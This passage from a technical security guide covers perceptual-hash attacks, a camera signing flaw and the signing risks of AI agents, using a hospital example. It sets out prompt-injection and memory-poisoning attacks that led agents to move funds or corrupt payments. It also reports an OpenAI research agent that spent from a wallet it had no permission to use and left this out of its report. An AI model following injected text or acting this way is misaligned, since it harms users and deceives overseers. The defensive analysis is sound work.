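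2. **Private set intersection** lets two parties find the items their lists share without revealing the rest. In a simplified version with arithmetic modulo 101, Apple raises a database hash of 2 to a secret power, 3, and puts the result, 8, on every phone. The phone picks its own secret power, 5, and computes 8^5, which is 44, as an encryption key. It sends Apple its photo's hash raised to the power 5. If that hash is also 2, Apple receives 32 and computes 32^3, which is 44, the key. If the hash is 3, Apple receives 41 and gets 39, which decrypts nothing. The phone doesn't know Apple's secret power, so it can't tell whether the photo matched.
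3. **Threshold secret sharing** keeps the results unreadable until an account has enough matches. The phone uploads an encrypted "safety voucher" with each photo, containing its hash and a small version of the image. A match gives Apple only one share of the key to these contents. Suppose the key is 20 and the phone hides it on the line y = 20 + 7x. One match reveals the point (1, 27), which fits every possible key. A second reveals (2, 34), and the two points determine the line. Apple expected to set the threshold at 30 matches, which requires a more complicated curve.

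In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, a review that Apple commissioned, Pinkas states that Apple's system combines well-established cryptographic techniques, including encryption, secret sharing and private set intersection. The system uses NeuralHash, which is not a cryptographic technique, to determine which images match.

### Forcing a match and avoiding one

In August 2021, a programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar extracted NeuralHash, which was already present in Apple's operating systems, and Cory Cornelius then produced two different images with the same hash. *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a post on the security blog Educated Guesswork, distinguishes two attacks that knowledge of the algorithm makes possible. In forgery, an attacker alters a harmless picture so that its hash matches one in the database, then sends it to someone innocent. In evasion, the attacker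 alters an image whose hash is in the database so that it no longer matches.

A forger can use gradients, as in other attacks on neural networks. Suppose the hash has three bits and the network's final numbers for a holiday photo are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, so its hash is 101. The forger wants 110, and uses the gradients to adjust the pixels until the numbers are 0.3, 0.01 and −0.01. This doesn't work on a cryptographic hash, because its output doesn't show how close a failed attempt was.

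In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) tested both attacks on 10,000 ordinary pictures, with the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs standing in for the secret database. They aimed each picture at the closest dog hash and forced a match for 90.81% of the pictures, usually with slight changes, though some had visible patches of colour. A forger who knows only a few database hashes would have fewer to choose from, so might succeed less often, but could try many starting pictures.

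Evasion was easier. The attack changed at least one bit of every picture's hash, after about five optimisation steps on average. Changing one bit is enough only if the system requires an exact match. Educated Guesswork assumed that it did, but other researchers read Apple's documents as allowing near matches. It matters little which reading is correct, because the attack also succeeded on every picture when it had to change half the bits. Some edits available in any image editor changed more than 30% of the bits, and making them requires no knowledge of the algorithm.

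### What each safeguard answered

Apple's threat model (2021) described several safeguards. Apple had compared 100 million harmless photos with the real database and found three false matches. For safety, it assumed a false-match rate of one in a million per photo, then chose the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, a library of a million photos would produce one false match on average. If matches were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be less than 1 in 10^32.

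The probability calculation assumes that pictures match independently. That assumption fails against a forger, because someone who can craft one matching picture can craft 31. It could also fail by accident if a burst of nearly identical photos all match.

| Safeguard | What it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 30 matches | Occasional accidental matches | A forger who sends enough pictures |
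| Secret database | Forgers who have no listed image | Anyone who has one can compute its hash |
| Entries only from organisations in at least two jurisdictions | One government adding political images | Governments that cooperate |
| Second, secret hash on the server | Pictures crafted to match NeuralHash alone | Pictures that match both hashes |
| Human review | False reports to the authorities | Loss of privacy; a flood of false matches |

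The second hash helps only if an image crafted to match NeuralHash is no more likely than any other image to match the second hash. Educated Guesswork speculated that Apple's second hash had a similar structure to NeuralHash, and suggested publishing statistics on how often the two produced the same false matches. *Atkscopes* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a single attack method that works on NeuralHash, PhotoDNA (Microsoft's widely used perceptual hash) and two others. The attack prevents matches rather than forcing them, so it doesn't show that a forger could make an image that also matches a secret second hash, but it does suggest that different perceptual hashes share weaknesses.

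Human review is the strongest protection against a false accusation. Reviewers would look at a small version of each matching picture and report only abuse images. However, when a match was false, they would still see an innocent person's photos. If an attacker sent 31 crafted pictures to each of 1,000 people, and these also passed the second hash, reviewers would have to examine 31,000 pictures. An attacker could also start with legal pornography, which reviewers might mistake for abuse images at low resolution.

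None of the safeguards stops evasion, and the threshold makes it easier because an account only has to stay below it. Educated Guesswork points out that users could avoid the scan by turning off iCloud Photos, so Apple's design assumed that few would seriously try to evade it. The cryptography also hid attacks in progress, because phones added fake vouchers to keep Apple from counting matches below the threshold. This protected users' privacy, but it also prevented Apple from seeing a forger's first 30 matches.

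Apple postponed the launch in September 2021 and had scrapped the plan by 2023, according to the blog post *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection*. NeuralHash remains on Apple's devices, but the company hasn't disclosed why.

### Faces that match without an attacker

In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for matches between unaltered photos. An ideal 96-bit hash should produce its first accidental match after about 2^48 (280 trillion) images. In a set of 202,599 celebrity portraits, NeuralHash produced its first match after about 70,000 images and twelve matches in total. It produced none in a set of the same size containing pictures without people.

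NeuralHash's bits are less random for faces. Two images agree on a bit with probability 0.5 if that bit is 1 in half of all images, but with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 if it is 1 in 80% of them. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits were noticeably unbalanced. That imbalance alone would reduce the number of images expected before the first match only to 2^43.5, but the bits also depend on one another. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that NeuralHash distinguishes faces about as well as an ideal hash of 30.7 bits.

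Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's projected false-positive rate of 5.46% for 100 million faces is the share of photos that would match any other photo in the collection, not the share that would match Apple's database. A hash of 30.7 bits gives two particular faces about one chance in 1.7 billion of matching. A database with 1,700 similar portraits would therefore produce one false match per million photos, which is Apple's worst-case assumption. Apple measured a much lower rate against the real database, perhaps because its test photos included few portraits. Open Privacy objected that outsiders knew almost nothing about those photos. The celebrity portraits aren't typical either, since most show a face from the front. Apple told Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel that it had reproduced all their NeuralHash results.

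The same tests showed that perceptual hashes also miss many matches. NeuralHash gave different hashes to at least 64.7% of the portraits that duplicated or closely resembled another, although accepting near matches would lower that figure. PhotoDNA, which accepts near matches, missed 24.1% and produced one false match with a strict limit on how much the hashes could differ. A looser limit reduced the misses to 17.8% but produced 32 false matches.

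Microsoft never published PhotoDNA's algorithm, and this secrecy delayed analysis of its internal workings from 2009 until March 2026, when Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel presented the first such analysis in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*. CyberInsider reports that their reconstruction produced the same hashes as PhotoDNA across large collections of images, and that Microsoft confirmed that at least some of their attacks affect the version in use.

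Evasion is harder for attackers who lack the algorithm. In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues found that PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and Meta's PDQ resisted evasion fairly well under realistic limits on queries and visible changes. A system that runs on the user's phone can't rely on this, because the user has the algorithm.

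In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) cut the success rate of evasion by attackers with full knowledge of the system from 98.6% to 11.8%, averaged over eight hashes. They compare several noisy copies of each image, and also alter the original imperceptibly before its owner publishes it. The second measure suits a news agency that wants to trace its photos, but nobody can apply it to abuse images already circulating. The researchers did not test the defence against targeted forgery.

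### A camera that signed a picture it had not taken

Content Credentials are signed records of an image's origin and edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the standard. A camera that supports it signs each new photo, and a certificate links the signing key to the manufacturer.

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, mainly for media organisations and other creators who need a high level of trust. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that a user, Adam Horshack, had got the camera to sign a picture taken with a different one. The Z6III can combine two exposures into one photo, and it accepted a file from the memory card as one of them. Horshack left the lens cap on for the other, so the signed result was the imported picture, and it passed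 the public verification tool.

Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* explains that the camera did not check whether the imported file was authentic before signing the result. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

Nikon suspended the service on 5 September and then announced it would revoke every certificate it had issued. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates. Revocation also depends on whoever checks the image, and heise online's *Photo news* reports that other verification sites still accepted the false pictures.

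### A broken signature and a deceived signer

The camera's key signed exactly the bytes that the camera gave it, and every mathematical check was correct. Horshack had not broken the signature, which would have let him sign a picture without the camera or change a signed one without detection. Engineers would then have had to replace the algorithm or the stolen key. Here, the camera would have produced the same false credential even with a stronger algorithm or a better-protected key.

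The fix therefore has to be in the camera's software, which must either refuse to sign photos that contain imported material or record that they contain it. Revocation limits the damage but also affects honest photographers, because no one can tell their photos from Horshack's by the signature alone. Even a repaired camera can be used to photograph a screen. The signature then correctly shows that light reached the sensor, but a viewer may take it as evidence that the scene was real.

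The weaknesses of perceptual hashes and signed photographs can also combine. Websites often strip the signed record from an uploaded photo, so some systems use a watermark or perceptual hash, called a soft binding, to find the record again. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that perceptual hashes can produce false matches, which attackers can create deliberately. A forged picture could then be given the valid credentials of a genuine photograph. The report suggests human checks to reduce this risk.

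### Test the learned or physical step first

A team should test the learned or physical step before it considers the cryptography, as if nothing protected that step.

1. Remove the cryptography from the drawing, and from a test copy of the system if possible. Give the tester the model or device and its software.
2. Let the tester supply every input that a real attacker could, including imported files and unusual settings.
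3. Measure errors separately for each kind of input. NeuralHash's results for landscapes would have given no warning about faces.
4. Restore the cryptography, and record which successful attacks it stops and which ones it hides from the defender.

*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) shows why the order of testing matters. The paper proposes matching perceptual hashes under homomorphic encryption, and calls collision attacks impossible because an attacker cannot read the stored hashes. But anyone who knows the hash function and has an image whose hash is stored can compute that hash without breaking the encryption. A tester who began with the unprotected hash would probably have found this weakness first.

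In the hospital example, scanner signatures could show whether a clinic had altered a scan. Before relying on them, the hospitals should try to make a scanner sign something it did not record. If the scanner can import an earlier scan for comparison or combine several images into one, they should test those functions first. The assumption list should then state that the scanner signs only data from its own sensor, and give the software version tested.

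## Assistants that hold keys and sign

Horshack got a valid signature from a camera by choosing a file that the camera combined into a photo. An outside clinic may similarly be able to get one from the hospitals' assistant by choosing the words of a referral letter. The assistant is an agent, a language model that can use tools without asking a person at each step, and one of its tools signs orders. This makes it a signing oracle for anyone who controls part of the text it reads. An access token, which lets software use another service such as a laboratory's booking system, creates the same problem, except that the attacker gets an action in that service instead of a signature.

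### From a letter to a signed order

1. A clinic sends a referral letter containing an instruction to order a CT scan at a private imaging centre.
2. A doctor asks the assistant to summarise the letter, so its text enters the same prompt as the doctor's question.
3. The model follows the instruction and requests a signature on the order.
4. The signing code confirms that the request came from the assistant, and signs.
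5. The ordering system verifies the signature and books the scan.

Every check is correct, since the signature came from the hospitals' key, the attested software is unchanged, and the letter arrived intact over TLS. But no doctor wanted the scan, and the patient receives a needless dose of radiation.

Forough and colleagues explain why ordinary access control doesn't prevent this. In a conventional service, fixed code determines which operations to perform, whatever the data contains. In an agent, the model selects them based on text that may come from an attacker.

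### Wallets that paid the wrong people

Some of the clearest evidence comes from cryptocurrency, where a signed transfer moves money at once and nobody can reverse it. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng et al., 2025) tests ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade and post on social media. The language model in ElizaOS can request a transfer but never sees the private key, yet a stranger on the social network X still got the agent to send real funds with a reply.

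Marking outside text as untrusted data stopped that attack but not planted memories. ElizaOS stores conversations from every platform in one database and retrieves them as context for later requests. Patlan and colleagues planted a false history through the chat service Discord. When someone on X later requested a transfer, the agent sent test currency to the attackers' address instead.

In a larger test on four models, ordinary prompt injection almost always failed against the most advanced one, but planted memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. Extra training cut the success rate on a smaller model from 85.1% to 1.7%, though only for single-step tasks. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the method still works. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists poisoned memory among the ways four research teams broke agents within ten days in July.

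Attackers have also stolen money this way outside research. Bankrbot, an agent that carries out trades requested in plain language, creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and had created one for the chatbot Grok. According to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, an attacker posted a coded message that Grok decoded in a public reply. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command and moved tokens worth about $200,000, of which 80% was later returned. Bankrbot's developers had once blocked commands from Grok's replies but did not carry the block over to the latest version.

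In May 2026, Bankr said an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) quotes a security specialist who blames the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. One victim suspected the attacker had obtained the private keys some other way, so this case is weaker evidence.

An agent can misuse a wallet even when no attacker is involved. In June 2026, an OpenAI research model needed to pay fees on a test network. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model failed to get free tokens and then spent some from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real value, but *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) states that the model left the spending out of its own report. The hospitals' record of signed orders should therefore come from the signing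 software, never from the assistant's account.

### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent shop and pay for a user under mandates, which are signed statements of what the user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes closed mandates, which authorise one particular purchase, from open mandates, which set limits in advance, such as a maximum price, and name the agent's key. Under an open mandate, the agent can use that key to sign closed mandates within the limits while the user is away.

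AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The merchant and the payment companies reduce the damage by using ordinary code to check each purchase against the user's limits.

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) describes an early test in which the researchers hid an instruction in a product description, and the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. A malicious user's prompts exposed another customer's data in two of ten trials. The mandates remained valid throughout. The test used only one model and one shopping request.

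Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a larger test on the unmodified sample software for version 0.2. Instructions in a merchant's text made the agent look up another customer's payment methods in 90% of trials and corrupted the signed cart in 56%. These rates reflect a persistent attacker, because the researchers had reworded both attacks over three rounds, starting from success rates of 32% and 14%.

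In their third attack, the merchant's text contained no instructions but made false claims, for example that the cheaper product had been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. An agent running on a newer model chose the more expensive product in 73.3% of trials. Rates for 17 Google models ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%, while Claude Opus 5 chose it in only 1.2% of trials.

A filter that looks for commands will miss a false statement of fact. In the hospital example, a letter might falsely state that a patient has a metal implant, which could lead the assistant to order a CT scan instead of an MRI. The letter might also deceive a doctor, but a doctor could call the clinic to check.

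How the text arrives also matters. Google's consumer assistant rejected a false claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but accepted it in all twelve when it read the same sentence on a web page. The hospitals should therefore test their assistant with letters that arrive through the archive, because typed examples could make it look much safer than it is.

### Keys outside the model's process

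A separate signing service can hold the key and accept requests from the assistant, which prevents an attacker from copying the key and using it elsewhere. Such copying is a danger with agents that store their own credentials. MITRE (2026) added four case studies to ATLAS about OpenClaw, an agent that works directly on its user's files and accounts. In one, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed on the internet and could read credentials for connected services from the configuration file. OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026) records a case in which malware stole keys, configuration files and memory logs.

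If a separate service signs for the assistant, an intruder can obtain signatures only while they can influence the assistant. ElizaOS had this separation and still sent funds to the attackers, so the service must check the contents of each request as well as its sender.

Services that relay traffic between agents and language models may also alter a request. Frances's *Researchers Warn Malicious AI Agent Routers Can Steal Crypto* describes a study of 428 such services. Nine inserted malicious code into the agents' tool calls, and one took cryptocurrency from a researcher's wallet. A signing service that trusts the assistant would sign the altered request.

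### Short-lived and narrow credentials

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the damage an agent can do grows with the permissions it holds. The hospitals could issue a credential that covers one patient and expires after ten minutes. An instruction in that patient's letter then couldn't produce orders for anyone else, but it could still produce a false order for her, because the attack happens while the doctor has her file open.

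The credential should also work only once. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. This rule depends on the agent's compliance, although the protocol counts the agent as a potential attacker. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates but need not. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) uses single-use numbers to address the reuse of mandates. Louck and colleagues report that this check takes about 3.8 milliseconds. In the hospital, the ordering system should refuse any credential it has already accepted.

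### Limits by amount and recipient

Louck and colleagues applied several checks to purchases that false claims had corrupted, using results from 27 models.

| What the false claim achieved | Purchases | What catches all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the attacker's account | 634 | A list of permitted payees |
| A price above the one displayed | 534 | A ceiling at the requested price |
| An extra item, with the total unchanged | 597 | A comparison with the displayed listing; the ceiling lets them through |
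| A dearer product | 567 | A tight ceiling; a generous one lets them through |

These checks compare names and numbers, so they work however the attacker words the text. But they do nothing if nobody sets the limits. AP2's sample agent for users who are present left the limits empty, and the accompanying software treats an empty list as no violation.

For the hospitals, the equivalent limits cover which tests the assistant may order, from which laboratories, and how many per day. A list of approved imaging centres would block the scan in the clinic's letter, but not an unnecessary blood test at the hospital's own laboratory. Limits also can't detect a missing order. If a letter falsely says that the patient had her follow-up scan last week, the assistant may order nothing, which leaves no signature to check.

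### Confirmation on a separate display

Telling the model to ask for confirmation is not enough. Patlan and colleagues tried this and found that an attacker could often get past it by planting a false memory that the user had already approved the action. In another of MITRE's case studies, a malicious link could change OpenClaw's settings to turn confirmation off. AP2 instead requires a trusted display that runs without a language model and shows the user what they are about to sign.

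The display can still mislead. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to AP2, including a display whose summary differs from the signed data and a display hijacked by an attacker to show a decoy. The paper also demonstrates an attack in which the display hides nothing.

1. A user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. A recent change to the agent's instructions has weakened its rule about reporting departures from such limits.
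2. The merchant's catalogue claims that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80.
3. The agent prepares an open mandate with a ceiling of $80 and no restriction on who receives the money.
4. The display describes both changes as room for adjustment at checkout, and the user approves.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera.

Aviv and colleagues recommend that the display show the exact maximum, indicate clearly when payees are unrestricted, and sign only the bytes it has shown. It should also reject a maximum above the user's own limit. A merchant's text may include a price but must never be used to justify raising the limit.

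People also stop reading the prompts if they have to confirm everything. Louck and colleagues asked for confirmation only when the agent chose a product that cost more than the cheapest suitable one. This rule flagged all 68 successful attacks in the test, as expected, because each attack promoted a more expensive product. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases, and none of those 16 requests stated a budget.

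If a doctor notices nine out of ten false orders, an attacker who sends 20 letters has about an 88% chance of getting at least one false order approved (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88). The hospital should treat the first rejected false order as an attack and stop processing letters from that clinic until someone has investigated.

### Tracking what influenced a request

The software around the model can label each piece of text with its source and attach those labels to any request that follows. The signing service could then require confirmation whenever the prompt contained text from outside the hospital. The labels must also cover stored memories. MITRE found that OpenClaw kept web pages, user commands and output from third-party add-ons in the same memory, without trust levels or expiry dates.

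In a hospital, this rule would flag almost every order, because most follow from a referral. A finer rule would let the assistant take facts from a letter, such as the patient's symptoms, but not the choice of test or laboratory. That would block the instruction to use the private imaging centre, but not the false claim about a metal implant, because implants are something a letter should report. The confirmation screen should therefore show where the reason for each order came from, so that the doctor knows when the only evidence is one outside letter.

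### What confidential hardware adds

Confidential hardware can protect the signing service's key and limits from the cloud operator, although the hardware attacks described earlier show that this protection is incomplete. Forough and colleagues describe Omega, a platform that uses attestation to control which tools an agent may use. The hospitals could run the signing service in its own confidential virtual machine and use attestation to confirm that the approved limits are in force. Unlike the model, the service is small enough for a person to review.

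Forough and colleagues place the effects of prompt injection outside the hardware's protection, because the hardware can't check whether a request reflects what a doctor wanted. The problem grows when one agent delegates to another. Attestation can identify the software at each step, but Forough and colleagues know of no standard mechanism that proves the final action stayed within what the user authorised.

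The hospitals should probably take the order-signing key away from the assistant. It can prepare each order, and the doctor can approve it on the ordinary ordering screen, which then requests the signature. Approving 30 orders a day at ten seconds each would take a doctor about five minutes.

### Questions for a reviewer

These questions apply to any component that turns a model's output into a signature.

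1. Whose text can reach the model before it requests a signature, including through stored memories and other agents' replies?
2. What does the signing code check besides the identity of the requester, and could a model's output change the result of that check?
3. Could someone who reads the agent's files or memory copy the key?
4. What is the most harmful request that passes every limit, and how many of these could the agent make before anyone noticed?
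5. If a limit is missing, does the signing code refuse the request or treat it as unlimited?
6. Who sees the exact content before the signature, and can the agent alter that display or turn it off?
7. Can one approval produce two signatures?
8. Does the signing code keep its own log, and does each entry identify the text that was in the prompt?
9. Does the team repeat its attack tests after every change to the model, its instructions or the surrounding code?

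## Last step: rank, test and record the threats

After examining every component, a team has a long list of findings, from a costly attack on server hardware to a letter that anyone could write. It must then decide which to fix first, check that the fixes work, and record the risks it accepts. It can track all of this in a threat register, a table with one row per threat.

Each row lists the attacker and the condition the attack would break. It also gives an evidence level: theory (a proof or an argument), laboratory (someone has carried out the attack on a test system) or field (attackers have used it on real victims). The row should state what the attack requires in queries, money or access, because nobody can check an entry like "difficult".

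### The hospitals' register

The following table describes eight threats in the hospital example.

| Threat | Attacker | Condition broken | Evidence | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key recovery from retries | The cloud company, or an intruder there | The server learns nothing from the decryption of its own ciphertexts | Laboratory | About 27,000 replies, or five weeks |
| Overflow | Nobody, or a clinic that sends unusual scans | Every value stays in its planned range | Laboratory | One scan |
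| Poisoned update | Another hospital | Every update in the sum is honest | Laboratory | One round, or about 180 if proofs limit its size |
| Backdoor in the signed model | The vendor, or an intruder there | The model has no hidden behaviour | Theory, for one that no efficient test can find | Control of training |
| Copied tuning | Any hospital | Scores reveal little about the model | Laboratory | A year of ordinary scans |
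| Topics read from traffic | A network observer | Message size and timing reveal nothing secret | Laboratory | Recorded traffic and sample conversations |
| Forged attestation | Cloud staff | No attestation key has left a chip | Laboratory | Under $1,000 and access to a server |
| Order that no doctor wanted | An outside clinic | The assistant signs only what a doctor approved | Field, with cryptocurrency wallets | One letter |

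The rest of the register covers the consequences and the response.

| Threat | Damage | Chosen defence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key recovery from retries | Exposure of every scan under one hospital's key | The same visible behaviour for every result; uniform keys | A reaction missing from the drawing |
| Overflow | A missing or wrong result for a patient | Overflow search; a radiologist reads failed scans | Wrong scores that look plausible |
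| Poisoned update | A planted mistake at all twelve hospitals | Norm-bound proofs; tests on outside scans | A trigger that no test scan contains |
| Backdoor in the signed model | Wrong diagnoses of the vendor's choosing | Comparison with the joint model | A scan altered to fool both models |
| Copied tuning | Loss of the vendor's trade secret | Daily quota; contract | Nearly all of it, which the vendor accepts in writing |
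| Topics read from traffic | An outsider learns of a patient's illness | Replies on a fixed schedule | The ten-second band of each reply |
| Forged attestation | Exposure of scores and letters, and perhaps of CKKS keys | A second provider; a list of approved processors | That provider's own technicians |
| Order that no doctor wanted | Needless radiation, or the wrong test | The doctor signs on the ordering screen | A false statement that also convinces the doctor |

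Only the unwanted order has field evidence, but the other attacks aren't necessarily rare. People notice an emptied wallet at once, while recording traffic or tapping memory wires leaves no trace, so "laboratory" in those two rows may only mean that nobody has caught an attacker.

### Why a single score fits a chain poorly

Many security teams would replace most of these columns with one number, usually a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS rates a software flaw from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker can use it and how much harm follows. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* says that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), from FIRST, the non-profit that owns the system, says the base score measures severity without regard to where the software runs.

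CVSS rates individual flaws, but FIRST allows an analyst to combine the scores of flaws that an attacker exploits in sequence. Suppose one flaw lets a stranger run code with little effect, and another lets a local user take over the machine. The score for the chain combines the ease of the stranger's attack with the damage from the takeover.

This works because the takeover is already the damage listed for one of the flaws. In the reaction attack, key recovery is not the damage listed for either part. A false reply spoils one diagnosis and a retry on its own harms nobody, so combining them by FIRST's rule gives only the damage of one spoiled diagnosis. An analyst who already knows about the attack can score it as a single flaw, but the method does not help anyone discover it.

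CVSS also doesn't account for the number of queries an attack needs. Version 3.1 calculates how easy an attack is by multiplying 8.22 by four factors: the attacker's location, the attack's complexity, the privileges it needs, and whether a user other than the attacker must take part. Bian and colleagues needed between 338 and about 109,000 queries, depending on the size and type of key. All of those attacks would get the same score, although at 300 queries a day the shortest would take just over a day and the longest about a year.

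DREAD, a method developed by Microsoft, averages scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. A team might give the hospital's retry 0 for damage and affected users, 10 for reproducibility and exploitability, and 5 for discoverability. The retry harms nobody, but it averages 5 out of 10 because the other three scores offset the zeros. According to EC-Council's *What Is the DREAD Model?* (2022), Microsoft abandoned the method over concerns about its subjectivity. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *DREAD Threat Modeling* notes that various companies and government organisations still use it.

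Labels such as "high" can mislead too. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated attacks on language-model systems with both CVSS and OWASP's risk rating. Under OWASP's method, an attack that scored 33.1 was rated medium and one that scored 32.1 was rated high. The label depends on separate bands for likelihood and impact, and only the attack with the lower score had an impact in the high band.

### The case for scores

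A security team may face thousands of known flaws and needs some way to sort them. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of more than 600 security professionals, 63% of whom said they could not act on all the alerts they received. CVSS scores are one way to sort flaws, and each score comes with a short code that lists every choice behind it, so another analyst can check it.

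Koscinski and colleagues compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws in Microsoft products and found very little agreement, but CVSS tended to give higher scores to flaws that attackers later used. Another system, which predicts exploitation, did worse. Fewer than 20% of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited flaws had a predicted chance of exploitation above 50% before they were listed.

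*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses attack–defence trees, diagrams that divide an attacker's goal into steps and attach defences to them. It gives each step its own CVSS score for ease of attack, taken from a similar published vulnerability. Finding a similar one would be hard for the forged attestation, since Intel did not plan to list the earlier interposer attacks as vulnerabilities. The method also leaves out effects that spread to other systems, which cause most of the damage in the hospitals' chains.

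The hospitals should therefore use CVSS for ordinary software flaws, such as the one in PyTorch's file loading, and the full register for any threat that involves two components.

Separating severity from priority helps to order the register. SAFECode's *Threat Modeling at Scale* (2023) defines severity as a flaw's impact on the system and priority as how soon the team should fix it. The vendor's backdoor could do more harm than the retry, but hiding the retry takes almost no effort, and the cloud company already has the access it needs to exploit the retry. Before any patient's scan enters the system, the hospitals should fix the retry first, then the unwanted orders, the forged attestation and overflow. The fixed schedule for replies is easy enough to add at the same time. Norm-bound proofs have to be ready before joint training begins, whatever their rank, because the hospitals cannot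 easily remove a poisoned update afterwards.

### How to search for chains

A chain often begins where one party can influence a component's input and that party or another can see how the component reacts. The team can search for such places systematically.

1. List every visible reaction in the drawing, including delays, silence and messages to third parties.
2. Beside each one, write everyone who can influence the input, even through another component.
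3. Write everyone who can see the reaction.
4. Where the same party appears in both lists, or two parties could cooperate, write what the reaction reveals and how often they can repeat it.
5. If the reaction feeds another component, continue from there until the chain reaches an asset or stops.

| Visible reaction | Who can influence the input | Who can see the reaction |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital resends a scan | The cloud company, through its reply; a clinic, through the scan | The cloud company |
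| The assistant gives a short or long answer | A clinic, through its letter; the cloud company, through the scores | The assistant's host; a network observer |
| The key broker accepts or refuses a machine | Anyone with an attestation key | The machine's operator |
| The ordering system books a test | A clinic, through its letter | The laboratory or imaging centre |
| A training round fails | Any hospital; the coordinating server | Every participant |

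These five reactions and the six roles in the attacker table make 30 pairs. At two minutes a pair, the search takes about an hour.

**From overflow to the secret key.** Overflow gives the hospital a reason to check its scores and resend scans, which lets the cloud company recover the key. A clinic's overflowing scans can also hide the extra failures the company causes. Certified ranges would remove the honest failures but would not stop the attack, because the company can make a reply fail without any overflow. To break the link between the check and the retry, the hospitals should behave the same way whatever the check finds, including in the message to the assistant.

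**From a forged attestation to stored scans.** A technician at the cloud company extracts an attestation key and uses it to pass off an unprotected machine as a confidential one. The key broker releases the assistant's keys to that machine, and the hospitals send it their decrypted scores. The company also has the matching CKKS ciphertexts. With enough unrounded scores, it may be able to recover a hospital's secret key and decrypt every scan from that hospital that the company has stored.

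The list of approved processors breaks this chain at the broker, though the broker would still accept a key from a listed server. Adding noise to the scores breaks the chain later and protects the CKKS key, but not the scores. Moving to a second provider is the strongest defence because it keeps scores and ciphertexts apart even if the hardware fails in a way that nobody has published yet.

### Defences that weaken other defences

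Marshall and colleagues recommend checking every query before it reaches the model and rejecting any that are malformed. The cloud server cannot run this check once the hospitals encrypt their scans.

The hospitals have to move the gate to their own computers, where it does nothing to stop a hospital that wants to copy the model. They should record this loss beside the encryption entry in the register, so that nobody later assumes the server is filtering inputs.

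Defences for the model itself can also conflict. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) notes that adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist altered inputs by including them in its training, can make private information easier to extract. If the hospitals harden their classifier this way, they should repeat their membership inference tests.

*AMULET* describes a software library for measuring such side effects across eight kinds of risk, but its modules do not cover overflow or reactions to decryption. *SoK* (2023) offers a framework for predicting these conflicts and notes that nobody has yet measured some of them. A team that adds a defence should therefore recheck the whole register, not just the row it meant to improve.

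### Tests and pass marks

The pass marks below are suggestions for hospitals that each send 300 scans a day.

| Test | What to do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow search before release | Run 3,000 scans that did not help to set the ranges, from every scanner in use; then search for overflows near each | No overflow in the unaltered scans; under 1% after the search |
| Identical replies | Have a test server return 5,000 valid and 5,000 invalid ciphertexts in random order; train a classifier on separate recordings of the hospital's outgoing traffic | The classifier is right 49% to 51% of the time |
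| Counted rejections | Send the decryption software 100 invalid replies under a test key, ten of them in the first week | An alarm at the tenth; a new key at the hundredth |
| Traffic classification | Train published classifiers on the assistant's own padded traffic, with HIV as the topic | The flagged conversations concern HIV no more often than the rest |
| Revoked attestation key | Declare one approved server compromised, without warning | Within an hour, the broker refuses that server and other systems reject every key it held |
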